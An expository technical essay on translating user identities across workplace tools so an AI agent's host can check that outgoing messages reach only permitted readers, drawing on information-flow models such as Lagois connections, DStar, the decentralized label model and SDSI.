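Teams takes its users from Microsoft's directory service, Entra ID, which gives every account an object ID. Microsoft's file services use similar IDs. Elastic's *Managing document access & permissions for content sources*, a guide for a search product that Elastic no longer updates, gives the example 32ad7bda-3de1-4a77-ee97-f3476c2cf58d, which contains no name or address. Groups and apps have object IDs of the same form, so the host can't tell from the ID alone whether it belongs to a person.

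Each object ID belongs to one organization's directory. If a company invites an outside auditor as a guest, its directory gives her a different object ID from the one at her own firm. Her sign-in name in the company's directory can look like `auditor_firm.example#EXT#@company.onmicrosoft.com`. This looks like an email address but isn't hers, so an agent that treats sign-in names as email addresses would fail to recognize her.

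In Microsoft Teams, all members of a team can read its standard channels. Only some of them can read a private channel, and a shared channel can include people from outside the team or the company. An app can request the members' names, addresses and object IDs, but it needs a permission that an administrator normally has to approve. The information the host can get therefore depends more on the app's permissions than on whether the user has editing rights.

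### Five kinds of mismatch

The simplest problem is that one person can have several identifiers. Elastic's guide covers services from seven companies and uses four kinds of user ID for them: email addresses for Google Drive, Dropbox and ServiceNow, usernames for GitHub, numbers for Box, and opaque strings for Atlassian and Microsoft. A person can also have two identifiers within one tool, such as two email addresses. Treating two identifiers for the same person as separate principals is called a *false split*.

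One identifier or display name can also stand for several people. Two colleagues may share the mailbox support@firm.example, or two people named Chen may both appear as "Chen" in a chat. A host that stores Slack user IDs without their workspace IDs also risks confusing two people. Treating two principals as one is called a *false merge*.

Some entries, such as Drive groups and domains, mailing lists and GitHub teams, refer to a set of people where the check expects one person. Comparing a group's address with a member's address gives the wrong answer, even though both addresses are correct and come from the same namespace. The host has to resolve the group into a list of its current members.

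Other accounts aren't people. Drive gives roles to service accounts, but none of its four permission types is specific to them. Slack marks bots with the field `is_bot`, but the field is false for Slackbot, Slack's built-in bot, so a host that relied on it would count Slackbot as a human member. Identifying an account as a bot also doesn't show which people can see what the bot receives.

Finally, the host can't list some readers. Blind-copied recipients, Drive permissions and GitHub collaborators are recorded, but not every user may see them. Elastic had a similar problem with SharePoint, Microsoft's document service. It couldn't access the built-in "Visitors" and "Owners" groups through the API, and advised customers to create equivalent groups elsewhere. No complete list exists for a secret gist or a Drive file open to anyone with the link, since anybody can forward the URL.

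A perfect record of which identifiers belong to the same principal would remove false splits and false merges, but it wouldn't show who is in a group, who operates a bot or who holds a link. Identity-mapping products such as Elastic's therefore solve only part of the problem.

### A finance file and a Slack channel

Suppose a file in Google Drive has two permissions. One is for the group finance@example.com, whose members are Alice, Bo and Chen Li. The other is for Dana, an outside auditor with the address dana@audit.example. Alice asks her agent to summarize the file and post the summary in a private Slack channel. Five accounts can read the channel:

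| Slack ID | Principal | Display name | Address in Slack | May read the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U01 | Alice | Alice | alice@example.com | Yes |
| U02 | Bo | Bo | bo@example.com | Yes |
| U03 | Chen Li | Chen | chenli@home.example | Yes |
| U04 | A bot | Reports | None | No |
| U05 | Chen Wu, a guest | Chen | chen.wu@partner.example | No |

Chen Li's address in the finance group is chen.li@example.com, but Chen signed up for Slack with a different address. Chen Wu works for another company. None of the file's permissions cover the bot.

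The *unauthorized remainder*, written A \ R, is the set of audience members who aren't in the reader set. The rule A ⊆ R holds exactly when this remainder is empty. When it isn't, its members are the people the host should name if it asks Alice to approve the post. Dana doesn't affect the calculation, because she isn't in the channel.

If the host compares strings, it has

R = {finance@example.com, dana@audit.example}
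A = {U01, U02, U03, U04, U05}.

The two sets share no members, so all five accounts remain. Alice would get a prompt to approve showing the summary to herself.

A better host resolves the finance group and looks up each Slack member's email address, so R now contains alice@example.com, bo@example.com, chen.li@example.com and dana@audit.example. Alice and Bo match, but Chen Li doesn't because Slack has a different address. The bot and Chen Wu don't match either, so the remainder is {U03, U04, U05}.

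With a correct identity mapping, the host also has a record that chenli@home.example and chen.li@example.com belong to the same person, so the remainder shrinks to {U04, U05}, the correct answer.

The host might instead try to repair the email mismatch by comparing display names. If it looks for a "Chen" among the file's readers, it finds Chen Li and correctly clears U03. But it also clears U05, Chen Wu, because the name "Chen" matches there too. The remainder is then {U04}, and the host wrongly treats Chen Wu as an authorized reader of the finance file.

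| How the host matches names | Unauthorized remainder | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing strings | {U01, U02, U03, U04, U05} | Rejects Alice, Bo and Chen Li |
| Resolving the group, then matching email addresses | {U03, U04, U05} | Rejects Chen Li |
| Using a correct identity mapping | {U04, U05} | None |
| Resolving the group, then matching display names | {U04} | Clears Chen Wu |

All four methods correctly block the post, so a test that recorded only whether the host blocked the call would pass them all. If somebody removes the bot from the channel, however, display-name matching finds nobody in the channel who lacks access to the file, and the agent posts the finance summary where Chen Wu can read it. The other three methods still block the post. If Chen Wu then leaves too, everyone remaining in the channel may read the file. The correct mapping now allows the post, but email matching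 still blocks it because of Chen Li, and string comparison blocks it because of every member.

The bad outcome can happen even if the bot isn't removed. With display-name matching, the approval prompt lists only the Reports bot. Alice may know the bot well and approve without learning that a guest from another company will also see the summary.

These calculations assume that Alice can share the file, since otherwise Drive doesn't return the full permission list to her agent. If she can only view it, the host can be sure only that Alice can read it. The cautious reader set is then {Alice}, and even a correct identity mapping gives the remainder {U02, U03, U04, U05}. Bo and Chen Li can also open the file in Drive, but Alice's agent can't learn this from the file's permissions.

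## Which translation errors leak data and which only block work

The reader set {Alice} wrongly leaves out Bo and Chen Li, but Alice may read the finance file, so the error can only stop her agent from sharing the summary. Matching display names caused a worse error by clearing a guest from another company, which could leak data. A host can't avoid all such errors, but when it is unsure about a name, it can choose whether to risk a leak or risk blocking work.

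### Lower and upper bounds

Let R be the true reader set of a value and A the true audience of a call. The host has neither. It computes R′ and A′ from whatever the tools return, and then tests whether A′ ⊆ R′. Suppose it computes them so that

R′ ⊆ R and A ⊆ A′.

If the test succeeds, then A ⊆ A′ ⊆ R′ ⊆ R, so A ⊆ R. Everyone who would see the value is allowed to read it, even if the host got both A′ and R′ wrong.

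R′ is then a lower bound on the readers, so everyone in it is allowed to read the value, though it may leave out some people who are also allowed. A′ is an upper bound on the audience, so it includes everyone who would see the message and possibly some people who wouldn't.

The host needs both bounds. If R′ includes someone who may not read the value, a message to that person alone passes the test, even if the host gets the audience exactly right. If A′ leaves out someone in the audience, the call passes whenever everyone else in the audience may read the value, even if that person may not. The bounds guarantee nothing about the calls that fail, many of which will be harmless.

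Joining values preserves lower bounds on their readers. If R₁′ ⊆ R₁ and R₂′ ⊆ R₂, then R₁′ ∩ R₂′ ⊆ R₁ ∩ R₂, so when the host combines two emails, it doesn't need to track which entries it was unsure about. A message sent to several places reaches the union of their audiences, so the union of the upper bounds on those audiences is an upper bound for the whole message.

In practice, the host should drop a principal it can't identify from the readers and keep it in the audience. The same principle covers other gaps in what the tools return:

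| What the host gets | If it describes readers | If it describes an audience |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier with no known match | Drop it | Keep it, matching nobody |
| A member list that stops early | Use the part that arrived | Assume anyone could be on the rest |
| An error instead of a list | Assume nobody may read | Assume everyone will see |

The last row matters because programs often turn a failed request into an empty list. An empty reader set blocks every call that has an audience, but an empty audience passes every check because the empty set is a subset of any set. Writing "unknown" in both sets is just as bad, because a string comparison would match the two entries and treat the unknown recipient as a permitted reader.

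The host doesn't need to know whose identifier it is handling if the identifier never leaves its namespace. When an agent takes a message from a Slack channel and posts it back to the same workspace, U04 among the readers and U04 in the audience are the same account, so the host can match them directly.

### The finance file again

In the finance-file example, the email-matching host was safe because it kept the three accounts it couldn't match, U03, U04 and U05, in the audience. Suppose a slightly different program looks up every channel member and keeps only those whose address belongs to a known reader, assuming the rest are irrelevant. Then A′ = {Alice, Bo}, the remainder is empty, and the agent posts the summary where Chen Wu can read it.

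A programmer could make a version of this mistake without any such theory. Code that builds the audience from email addresses and skips blank ones leaves out the Reports bot, which has no address. It would also leave out people from other organizations whose addresses Slack hides, and they are the people it is most important for the check to catch.

Now suppose Alice asks the agent to copy the channel's discussion into the finance file. The channel's members become the readers, and the people with access to the file become the audience. Dana, the outside auditor, didn't matter when the agent was posting to Slack. Her access to the file now blocks the copy, because she can't read the channel. The host can also safely leave out the bot this time.

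The Slack member list therefore has to be complete for one task but not for the other. The difference is clearer for a public channel, whose audience is the whole workspace, although the host may count only the people who have joined as its reader set. If a tool returns a single list called "members", the host has to infer which bound the list represents, and the checker can't detect a wrong inference. Kolluri and colleagues, like the earlier work they build on, assume that the tools' code is trustworthy, so the attacks they defend against don't include a tool returning an incomplete audience.

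### Why false merges are worse than false splits

Suppose now that the lists of identifiers are complete and only the identity mapping can be wrong. Let t(x) be the principal that an identifier x actually names, and h(x) the principal that the host's mapping assigns to it. A false merge is a pair of identifiers x and y with h(x) = h(y) but t(x) ≠ t(y). A false split is a pair with t(x) = t(y) but h(x) ≠ h(y).

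The check passes when every identifier *a* in the audience has some *r* in the reader set with h(a) = h(r). If the mapping contains no false merges, then t(a) = t(r), so the person behind *a* is one of the readers. This holds even if the mapping contains false splits, so it could have thousands of them and still leak nothing, though it would block a great deal of work. If the mapping falsely merges even one pair, *x* and *y*, a value that only *x* may read can go to *y*.

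Plain string comparison, with each string kept in its own namespace, treats every identifier as a separate principal. It therefore makes no false merges, but it blocks nearly everything that passes between tools. At the other extreme, a mapping that treated everybody as one person would protect no data, because it would never block a call.

False merges don't leak every time, which makes them hard to find by testing. Confusing Chen Li with Chen Wu does no harm on a file that both may open. The error also affects joins. Suppose only Chen Li may read one message and only Chen Wu may read another. The true intersection of readers is empty, but the merged mapping gives {Chen}, so the agent might send a summary of both messages to either of them.

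One wrong link can also create several false matches. If each Chen has three accounts that the host has correctly grouped, a wrong link between the two groups makes nine pairs of accounts falsely match. A missing link can split just as many pairs, but that only blocks messages.

Blocked messages aren't entirely harmless either, since each one may add to the approval prompts that people learn to accept without reading.

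### Rules that reverse the asymmetry

Some rules depend on two identifiers belonging to *different* people, and for those a false split does the damage.

Suppose Ana's team is planning a farewell party and labels its notes "everyone except Marco". The host stores the exception as marco@firm.example. If it hasn't linked that address to Marco's chat ID, U7750, it treats U7750 as a different person and lets Marco read the notes. A false merge would only be a nuisance, because if the host mistook Pia for Marco, Pia wouldn't get the notes.

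The host can remove some of this risk by turning the rule into a list of permitted people. It takes the company directory, deletes Marco and checks audiences against what is left. U7750 then matches nobody on the list, so the check blocks the message. But if the directory also has a second address for Marco, m.rossi@firm.example, the deletion misses it and the list still includes him. To keep R′ ⊆ R, the host has to delete every account that *might* be his. It therefore needs an upper bound on the excluded accounts, even though the resulting reader set must be a lower bound.

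Rules that require two people have the same weakness. A company may require one person to request a payment and another to approve it. If Ana requests it from ana@firm.example and approves it as ana-codes, a host that falsely splits these accounts counts two people. In the notation above, the rule requires t(x) ≠ t(y), but the host can only test h(x) ≠ h(y). That test is safe if the mapping has no false splits. If the mapping falsely merges Ben with Ana, the host refuses a valid approval from Ben.

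A mapping that records only yes or no can't satisfy both kinds of rule when it is uncertain whether some accounts match. It could instead record "same principal", "different principals" or "unknown" for each pair of accounts. A reader check would accept a match only on "same", and an approval rule would count two accounts as two people only on "different", so "unknown" would fail both.

### Lists of writers

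Costa and colleagues mostly mark data as trusted or untrusted, but they also describe integrity labels that list everyone who may have written a value. When two values are combined, the result's label is the union of their labels, because anyone who could have tampered with either input could have influenced the result. If W is the set of possible writers and T is the set of people whose text may trigger a payment, a natural rule is to allow the payment only if W ⊆ T.

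Here W takes the place of the audience, so it needs an upper bound. The host must keep a writer it can't identify in W, although it would drop the same person from a reader set. T needs a lower bound. Identity errors have the same effects as before because the rule is still a test of inclusion. If the host doesn't recognize Ben's chat ID, it refuses a payment that Ben was entitled to request. If it mistakes a stranger's login `ben` for Ben's, it treats the stranger's instructions as his.

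Empty lists are a risky default in this scheme. If a tool omits both fields of a label and the host fills them in with empty lists, the empty reader set is the most cautious setting, but the empty writer set is the most permissive, because it means that nobody could have tampered with the value.

Union also keeps false splits that intersection would have removed. If Ben wrote one message by email and another in chat, the combined label has two entries, ben@firm.example and U9032. This is harmless under W ⊆ T as long as the host recognizes both, but a rule that counts writers would count Ben twice.

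### Two organizations with different labels

So far, both sides have used the same kind of label and disagreed only about names. Organizations may also divide information differently, so a label on one side may have no exact equivalent on the other. *Secure Information Flow Connections* (Bhardwaj and Prasad, 2020) studies two organizations that each have their own lattice of labels, L and M, and want to exchange data in both directions. One map, α, translates labels from L to M, and another, γ, translates labels from M back to L.

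Both maps have to preserve order. If *l* ⊑ *l′* in L, then α(*l*) ⊑ α(*l′*) in M, so if one piece of information is more restricted than another in one organization, it never becomes the less restricted of the two in the other organization. This is enough if data only travels one way, but not if it makes a round trip. In an earlier paper, *Only Connect, Securely* (2019), Bhardwaj and Prasad describe a college and a university whose maps both preserve order, yet information that only the college's principal may see can travel to the university and come back with a label that lets the faculty read it.

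They therefore require the maps to form a Lagois connection, a structure that the mathematicians Melton, Schröder and Strecker introduced in 1994. (The name plays on the better-known Galois connection, which can itself allow leaks on a round trip.) Ståhl, Gondelman and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Extension of Lagois Connections for Secure Information Flow* (2026), write out its four conditions. For every *l* in L and every *m* in M:

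- *l* ⊑ γ(α(*l*))
- *m* ⊑ α(γ(*m*))
- α(γ(α(*l*))) = α(*l*)
- γ(α(γ(*m*))) = γ(*m*)

The two inequalities provide security by ensuring that data that goes out and comes back is at least as restricted as when it left. The two equations keep labels from becoming slightly more restrictive on every round trip.

Consider a firm with the levels public, staff, finance and board, and an auditor with the levels open, client and sealed, each in increasing order. They agree that γ translates open to public, client to finance, and sealed to board. Going the other way, α works like this:

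| Firm's label *l* | Auditor's label α(*l*) | Label on return γ(α(*l*)) |
|---|---|---|
| public | open | public |
| staff | client | finance |
| finance | client | finance |
| board | sealed | board |

All four conditions hold. The auditor has only one level for the firm's two middle levels, so a staff memo comes back marked finance, and some employees lose access to it. On a second trip, the memo goes out marked client and comes back marked finance again.

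Suppose the firm tries to help those employees by having γ translate client to staff. Both maps still preserve order, but a finance report now goes out as client and returns as staff, so every employee can read it. The condition *l* ⊑ γ(α(*l*)) fails for finance. If γ instead translated client to board, nothing would leak, but the staff memo would return as a board paper and then go out again as sealed, which breaks the condition α(γ(α(*l*))) = α(*l*).

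From these conditions, Bhardwaj and Prasad prove non-interference, which FIDES gives up because it would restrict an agent too much. The theorem concerns an observer who can see everything up to level *l* in one organization and level *m* in the other, where *m* = α(*l*) and *l* = γ(*m*). If two starting states look identical to this observer, the states reached from them by the same sequence of permitted steps also look identical. The theorem assumes that each organization's internal operations are already secure and that data crosses only through the agreed channel. It also considers only fixed sequences of steps, with any branching inside those internal operations, so it doesn't cover an agent whose choice of tool depends on a secret.

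### What happens to reader sets

Under the same conditions, translating a reader set into a coarse label and back can leave it empty. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only users, so the possible reader sets are {Ana, Ben}, {Ana}, {Ben} and ∅. A tool has two labels, public and private, as GitHub's MCP server does for confidentiality. Any set smaller than {Ana, Ben} has to become private. A private value that comes back may have started as {Ana} or {Ben}, so its new reader set must be at least as restrictive as both, and only ∅ is. Ana's own note therefore returns with no permitted readers, unless the host has kept the original reader set. If the host instead assigned {Ana} to every private value, Ana could also read Ben's private notes.

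Checking every reader set directly soon becomes impractical, since thirty people can form more than a billion sets. Bhardwaj and Prasad prove that if the principals, ordered by who may act for whom, have a Lagois connection, then so do the labels that mention them. The organizations can therefore negotiate a translation of principals and apply it to each name in a label instead of checking every set.

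However, this theory can't detect wrongly paired accounts. Suppose α maps Ana's email address to Ben's chat ID and Ben's address to Ana's chat ID, and γ reverses this exactly. Every label survives a round trip unchanged, so all four conditions hold, but a value that only Ana may read in the mail system becomes one that only Ben may read in chat. Two organizations can agree on what a level such as "client" means, but whether U4417 belongs to Ana is a fact that they can't settle by agreement.

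### When three systems form a loop

Agents usually have more than two tools, and checking each pair separately isn't enough. Ståhl and colleagues give a counterexample with three organizations. The first has the levels low, middle and high, while the other two have only low and high. The first and second organizations agree to translate middle to low, and low back to middle. The first and third translate middle to high, and low back to low. The second and third match low with low and high with high. Each pair forms a Lagois connection, but a middle document can go to the second organization as low, then to the third as low, and return to the first as low.

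A host with separate mappings between mail and chat, chat and code hosting, and code hosting and mail could have the same problem. Even if each mapping is one-to-one, applying all three in sequence could change Ana's address into Ben's.

Ståhl and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the connections contain no loops, or if every direct route between two systems gives the same translation. They checked these results with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. An agent's host can avoid loops by translating every tool's names to and from one central list of principals, since all its connections then meet at that list.

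But the central list has to be detailed enough. Ståhl and colleagues describe a chain in which the organizations at both ends have a certain label but the one in the middle doesn't. Data with that label has to take a more restrictive one in the middle, so it arrives at the far end with unnecessary restrictions. A central list that held only employees would similarly drop Dana from every reader set, even when both tools could identify her.

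### DStar

*Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008) describes DStar, a system for machines that don't share a set of labels. DStar gives each restriction a global name that any machine can import, rather than trying to find equivalents between two existing lattices.

A DStar label is a set of categories. A secrecy category restricts who may receive a message, while an integrity category restricts who may have sent it. In the main example, a payroll database has one secrecy category per employee and attaches that category to every message containing the employee's data. The program that prepares tax forms can then work on Ana's record but cannot send it to anyone else, even if the program is malicious.

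Categories inside an operating system have meaning only on that machine. Each machine therefore runs an exporter, the only process that sends and receives DStar messages over the network. With invented numbers, Ana's record would travel like this:

1. The database's machine labels the record with its local category 17.
2. The local exporter translates 17 into the global name of Ana's category.
3. The exporter checks a certificate showing that the category's owner trusts the exporter on the receiving machine.
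4. The receiving exporter translates the global name into its own local category, say 52, and its operating system delivers the record only to a process that may receive category 52.

In DStar, a category's global name contains its type, an ID number and the public key of the exporter that created the category. Two machines can both use the number 17 locally without causing a false merge, because their exporters have different keys. Anyone with the name can also use the key in it to verify the exporter's certificates, so DStar needs no central authority to issue names.

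The translation between local and global names is still a weak point. Zeldovich and colleagues warn that an attacker who corrupted it could make an exporter label an incoming secret with a category the attacker owns. Their rules for creating translations follow the asymmetry between merges and splits quite closely. Anyone may ask an exporter to pair an existing category with a newly created one, because this gives the requester no new power over the data. At worst, one category ends up with several local names. To pair two categories that already exist, the requester has to prove ownership of both.

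DStar also shows that dropping an unfamiliar entry isn't always safe. Each entry in a reader set gives somebody access, so losing one only makes the set stricter. But a secrecy category restricts access, so a receiving machine that ignored one it couldn't translate would remove a restriction the sender had imposed. DStar therefore needs a translation on both machines for every category in a message. An integrity category marks data as trustworthy, so losing one only makes the message count as less trustworthy.

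No machine has to trust another completely, because each category's owner decides which exporters may handle it. Trusting an exporter also means trusting the operating system beneath it. Linux doesn't enforce these labels, so there it means trusting all the software on the machine. A compromised exporter can reveal or alter anything its machine sends or receives through DStar, but it gains no power over categories whose owners never trusted it.

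Zeldovich and colleagues limit the damage further in their web server. When a user enters the right password, the machine that stores the user's data issues the front-end machine a certificate that covers the user's categories and expires after a few minutes. An attacker who takes over a front end can therefore harm only its current and recent users.

### What each approach requires in advance

With a Lagois connection, the two organizations have to agree on what labels mean before any data moves. The agreement can name only the few classes through which they exchange data, so neither side has to disclose its whole lattice. Either side can later reorganize the rest of its lattice without renegotiating, as long as the shared part keeps its structure and the new classes still fit around it. A useful agreement takes work, because translating everything to the other side's highest level would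 always satisfy the conditions but leave hardly anybody able to read the data.

DStar does not require agreement about levels. The machines have to use the same protocol and the same rule for comparing sets of categories, and they need one another's public keys. Owners can create categories and extend trust while the system runs. An administrator who adds a machine still has to copy keys and category names by hand, which Zeldovich and colleagues call tedious.

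Bhardwaj and Prasad object that DStar permits two-way communication only when the labels on both sides have matching structures, which they consider far too restrictive for most organizations. This seems too strong, because a DStar process may ignore the restrictions of any category it owns. Two processes with different labels can therefore communicate in both directions if they own the categories that separate them. Bhardwaj and Prasad do identify a real difference, though, because DStar carries a foreign restriction into the new machine unchanged and cannot express that one organization's "finance" corresponds to another's "client".

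Either approach would need something an agent's tools don't normally supply. For a Lagois connection, someone would have to write the translation between Ana's mail and chat identifiers, and nobody could tell from the four conditions whether it paired the right people. Under DStar's rule for existing categories, the host could link the two accounts only after someone had proved control of both.

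## Relating principals by delegation and by local names

A host doesn't need proof of control of both accounts if data will only travel one way. If Ana wants her emails to reach her chat account, the consent of whoever controls her mailbox is enough, since only the mailbox's data is at risk. Several older security models record such permissions one direction at a time. Some also let people choose their own names for one another, without a central list of principals.

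### Labels that show who set each limit

Myers and Liskov's decentralized label model, proposed in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997), uses labels that show who excluded a reader. A reader set such as {Ana, Ben} shows only that Chloe is excluded, not who excluded her. In the model, a label is a set of policies, each written *owner: readers*. The owner is a source of the data, and the readers are the principals to whom the owner is willing to release it. Data may go only to the readers whom every owner permits, called the effective readers.

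Take the two emails about the product launch that Ana's agent summarized for Ben, and count each sender as an owner. The summary's label is

{Chloe: Ana, Ben, Chloe; Dev: Ana, Ben, Dev}.

The effective readers are Ana and Ben, as in FIDES. The extra detail helps when Ana wants Chloe to see the summary too. Chloe's own policy already permits her, so only Dev's permission is missing. If Dev adds Chloe to the second policy, the effective readers become Ana, Ben and Chloe. Chloe can't make that change, because owners may relax only their own policies. With the plain set {Ana, Ben}, the host could determine that Chloe may not read the summary, but not whose permission is missing.

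Combining two values therefore keeps their policies separate. The join is the union of the two sets of policies, and the host may drop a policy only if another one already enforces it. Data with no effective readers can still become readable if an owner's policy is removed. In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), Myers and Liskov describe a user, Bob, who runs his tax data through a program called WebTax. The program needs a secret database belonging to its supplier, Preparer. Anything computed from both sources has the label {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}, which nobody may read. But Preparer has given WebTax its authority, so WebTax can remove Preparer's policy from the finished tax form, leaving {Bob: Bob}, which lets Bob read it. WebTax can't remove Bob's policy, so it can't pass his figures to anyone else even if its code is malicious.

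Applied literally, the model would not let Ana forward Dev's email to Chloe until Dev agreed, which is stricter than most offices want. A host could instead make Ana the owner of whatever arrives in her mailbox, so her approval would be enough. Separate owners would still matter for an agent that serves a whole team.

### One account standing in for another

Myers and Liskov connect principals through a relation called acts-for. If *p* acts for *q*, written p ≽ q, then *p* has all of *q*'s powers, so *p* may read whatever *q* may read and relax any policy *q* owns. Each member of a group acts for the group, so a file the finance group may read is open to every member. The relation is transitive, so if Carl acts for the manager role and the manager role acts for Amy, then Carl acts for Amy.

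The two ends of a link can also be two accounts of one person. Suppose the host wants to connect Ben's email address with his chat ID:

| Links on record | May Ben's emails go to his chat account? | May Ben's chats go to his mailbox? |
|---|---|---|
| U9032 ≽ ben@firm.example | Yes | No |
| ben@firm.example ≽ U9032 | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

With both links, each account has all the powers of the other, and the host can treat them as one principal. A single link is useful when the accounts aren't equally safe. If Ben stays logged in to the chat service on a shared tablet in the workshop, the host could record only ben@firm.example ≽ U9032. His chats could then go to his mailbox, but his emails would stay off the tablet.

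A wrong link also exposes data in only one direction. If U9032 is really Dev's account, the link U9032 ≽ ben@firm.example lets Dev see Ben's emails but doesn't let Ben see Dev's chats, whereas wrongly merging the two names would allow both.

With acts-for links, the audience check has to change slightly. Instead of looking for each member of the audience in the reader set, the host checks that

for every *a* in the audience and every policy in the label, a ≽ r for some reader *r* in that policy.

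In Myers and Liskov's later paper, the host tests each policy separately. Their 1997 version intersected the reader sets first and applied the links afterwards, which fails when the sets come from different tools. Suppose Ana's agent combines an email and a chat message that she and Ben may both read. The two tools name them differently, so the intersection is empty and the links have no reader to apply to. Under the later rule, Ben's address is a reader of the email, and if the host has the link ben@firm.example ≽ U9032, the address also acts for a reader of the chat message. The agent may therefore email Ben the summary. A host that stores plain reader sets can get the same result by translating every name before intersecting the sets.

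### Translating a label in safe steps

Myers and Liskov list four changes to a label that can never loosen it:

- removing a reader from a policy
- adding a policy
- adding a reader who acts for an existing reader
- replacing an owner with a principal who acts for that owner.

These steps are enough to translate a reader set from one namespace to another. For example, the set may be {Dev: ana@firm.example, ben@firm.example}, where the host has linked Ana's chat account, U4417, to her mailbox but hasn't linked Ben's. The host may add U4417 because it acts for ana@firm.example, which is already a reader. It may then remove both email addresses, which leaves {Dev: U4417}. The translated set omits Ben, who should be in it, because the host had no link for him, so it is a safe lower bound on the readers.

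A general rule decides whether any sequence of these steps leads from one label to another. Relabelling from L₁ to L₂ is safe exactly when every policy *I* in L₁ has some policy *J* in L₂ such that

- the owner of *J* acts for the owner of *I*, or is the same principal
- every reader named in *J* acts for some reader named in *I*.

Myers and Liskov proved that this rule is sound and complete for their model, so it permits every safe relabelling and no others. Bhardwaj and Prasad extended their own result about connecting two organizations' principals to the same model.

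Removing a reader is always safe, but it may have no effect. If a policy lists both ana@firm.example and U4417, and the two accounts act for each other, deleting the email address does not stop Ana from reading the data.

### Who may create a link

To add *p* ≽ *q*, a program needs authority to act for *q* but not for *p*, because the link only gives *p* more power. Someone with authority to act for the mailbox must therefore approve U9032 ≽ ben@firm.example, but the holder of the chat account doesn't need to. A two-way link needs approval from both sides.

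Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, had reached much the same rule while studying how a computer can tell who is making a request. Their principals include people, groups, machines, encryption keys, and channels such as a network connection or the wire from a terminal. Only a channel can deliver a statement to a computer directly. A host therefore receives a message from a logged-in session or a key that it takes to be Ana's, rather than from Ana herself.

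The relation *speaks for* fills this gap. A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B, if whenever A says something, one may proceed as though B had said it. For example, a particular encryption key may speak for an employee named Burrows. Two principals are equal exactly when each speaks for the other. To create a link, Lampson and colleagues use what they call the handoff axiom:

if A says that B ⇒ A, then B ⇒ A.

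A principal A can let any other principal B speak for it. Lampson and colleagues defend this axiom by pointing out that B could otherwise just ask A to repeat each statement. Only A and principals that already speak for A can grant this permission. An administrator who speaks for every mailbox in a firm could therefore let others speak for any of them.

Speaks-for is about requests and a reader set is about deliveries, but one can convert between them. Suppose ben@firm.example may read a file and U9032 speaks for ben@firm.example. A request from U9032 to read the file would then succeed, so sending the file to U9032 gives that account nothing it couldn't have obtained by request.

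The direction of a link still matters if the host keeps a central list of people. Suppose that the chat account U4417 and the mailbox ana@firm.example both speak for a principal called Ana. An email readable by "Ana" can go to the chat account, but an email readable by "ana@firm.example" can't unless the host also has the link Ana ⇒ ana@firm.example, which means that Ana speaks for her mailbox.

When Ben leaves the firm, every machine that has stored a link for him should drop it. Lampson and colleagues give each stored link an expiry date, because a machine that is offline would miss a notice to drop the link. A conclusion drawn from several links expires as soon as any of them does. Short lifetimes need a source that is always available, and such a source is hard to make highly secure. They therefore require two statements, a long-lived one from a well-protected source and a short-lived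 one from a service that stays online. An attacker who takes over the online service can at worst make a link last longer than it should.

### Names without a global directory

All these links need names for the things they connect. X.500, a standard from the 1980s, was meant to provide a worldwide directory that gave everyone a single name. In *SPKI Certificate Theory*, Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999) thought this would never happen, because organizations treat lists of their employees and customers as valuable or confidential, and too many bodies already issue names under their own rules.

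They also warn that a global name containing a person's ordinary name invites mistakes. Someone searching a long list will notice the familiar part and pay less attention to the rest, which an attacker can exploit. (The guest Chen Wu got past the display-name check in the finance-file example in the same way.) If a global identifier is necessary, they recommend a long, random-looking string with no recognizable part.

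Rivest and Lampson (1996), in *SDSI*, had proposed a system that needs no global names for people, and Ellison and colleagues adopted its naming scheme. SDSI's principals are public keys. The holder of the matching private key can sign statements, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. Each principal has its own name space, where it can give other principals any names it likes, so Ben and Dev may both correctly use `alice` for different people.

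People can use one another's names by chaining them together. If Ben wants to share a document with "alice's accountant", he doesn't need to know who that is. Suppose that Alice uses a firm called Brightbooks, where her accountant is Tom. Ben's host would resolve the name like this:

1. It looks up `alice` in Ben's name space and finds Alice's public key.
2. It looks up `accountant` in the name space of that key. Alice has signed a certificate that defines her `accountant` as "brightbooks's tom".
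3. It looks up `brightbooks` in Alice's name space, since the definition is hers, and finds the firm's public key.
4. It looks up `tom` in the firm's name space and finds Tom's public key, which is the answer.

In step 3, the host must not use Ben's name space, because Ben may use `brightbooks` to name a different company, whose `tom` would be a different person.

Who a name refers to depends on everyone along the chain. If Alice changes accountants, she signs a new definition, and "alice's accountant" then refers to someone else without Ben doing anything. This suits next year's tax documents better than a message Ben meant for Tom personally. SDSI lets a user attach a fingerprint of the expected result to a name, so the lookup fails if the result has changed.

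Local names suit workplace tools because each tool already issues identifiers in its own namespace. If the workspace and the mail service each had a public key, the host could resolve "chat's U4417" and "mail's ana@firm.example" separately. If both led to the same key, the two accounts would belong to the same principal. SDSI also has a special rule that turns each email address into a chain starting from the internet's domain name system, and users can override parts of the chain with their own definitions. Abadi (1998) later explained local names in terms of logic, complementing the step-by-step procedure for resolving them.

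Rivest and Lampson expect one person to hold several keys, perhaps one for ordinary work and another for traveling. Two different keys may therefore have the same owner, so they can't satisfy a rule that requires two people.

Local names could also improve approval prompts. If Ana has her own local name for U9032, the prompt can show "ben" because she chose it, not because the account's holder did. Someone still has to check the account before giving it that name. Rivest and Lampson insist that people do this by hand, because weighing the evidence about who owns a key takes human judgment. They expected a typical user to do it only about 5 to 20 times, since chains of names would cover everyone else.

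### Links that leak data

The rule that *q* must approve p ≽ q protects *q*, but *q* may have access to data that belongs to somebody else. Arden, Liu and Myers, in *Flow-Limited Authorization* (2015), describe a company, Acme, that lets its employees read its trade secrets. It labels them "Acme: Emp", where Emp is a principal for which every employee acts. One employee, Bob, wants to sell the secrets to a competitor, Rival, so he declares that Rival acts for him, which the rule allows. Because Bob acts for Emp, Rival now acts for Emp too, and Acme's system allows the secrets to be sent to Rival.

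Arden and colleagues call this the delegation loophole. Only Acme should be able to release data under a policy that Acme owns, but Bob has in effect released it by changing who counts as Bob. In an agent, he could disguise the link as ordinary account registration. If employees can register their own chat IDs, Bob can register one that belongs to a friend at Rival, and the host will treat it as Bob's and deliver Acme's files there.

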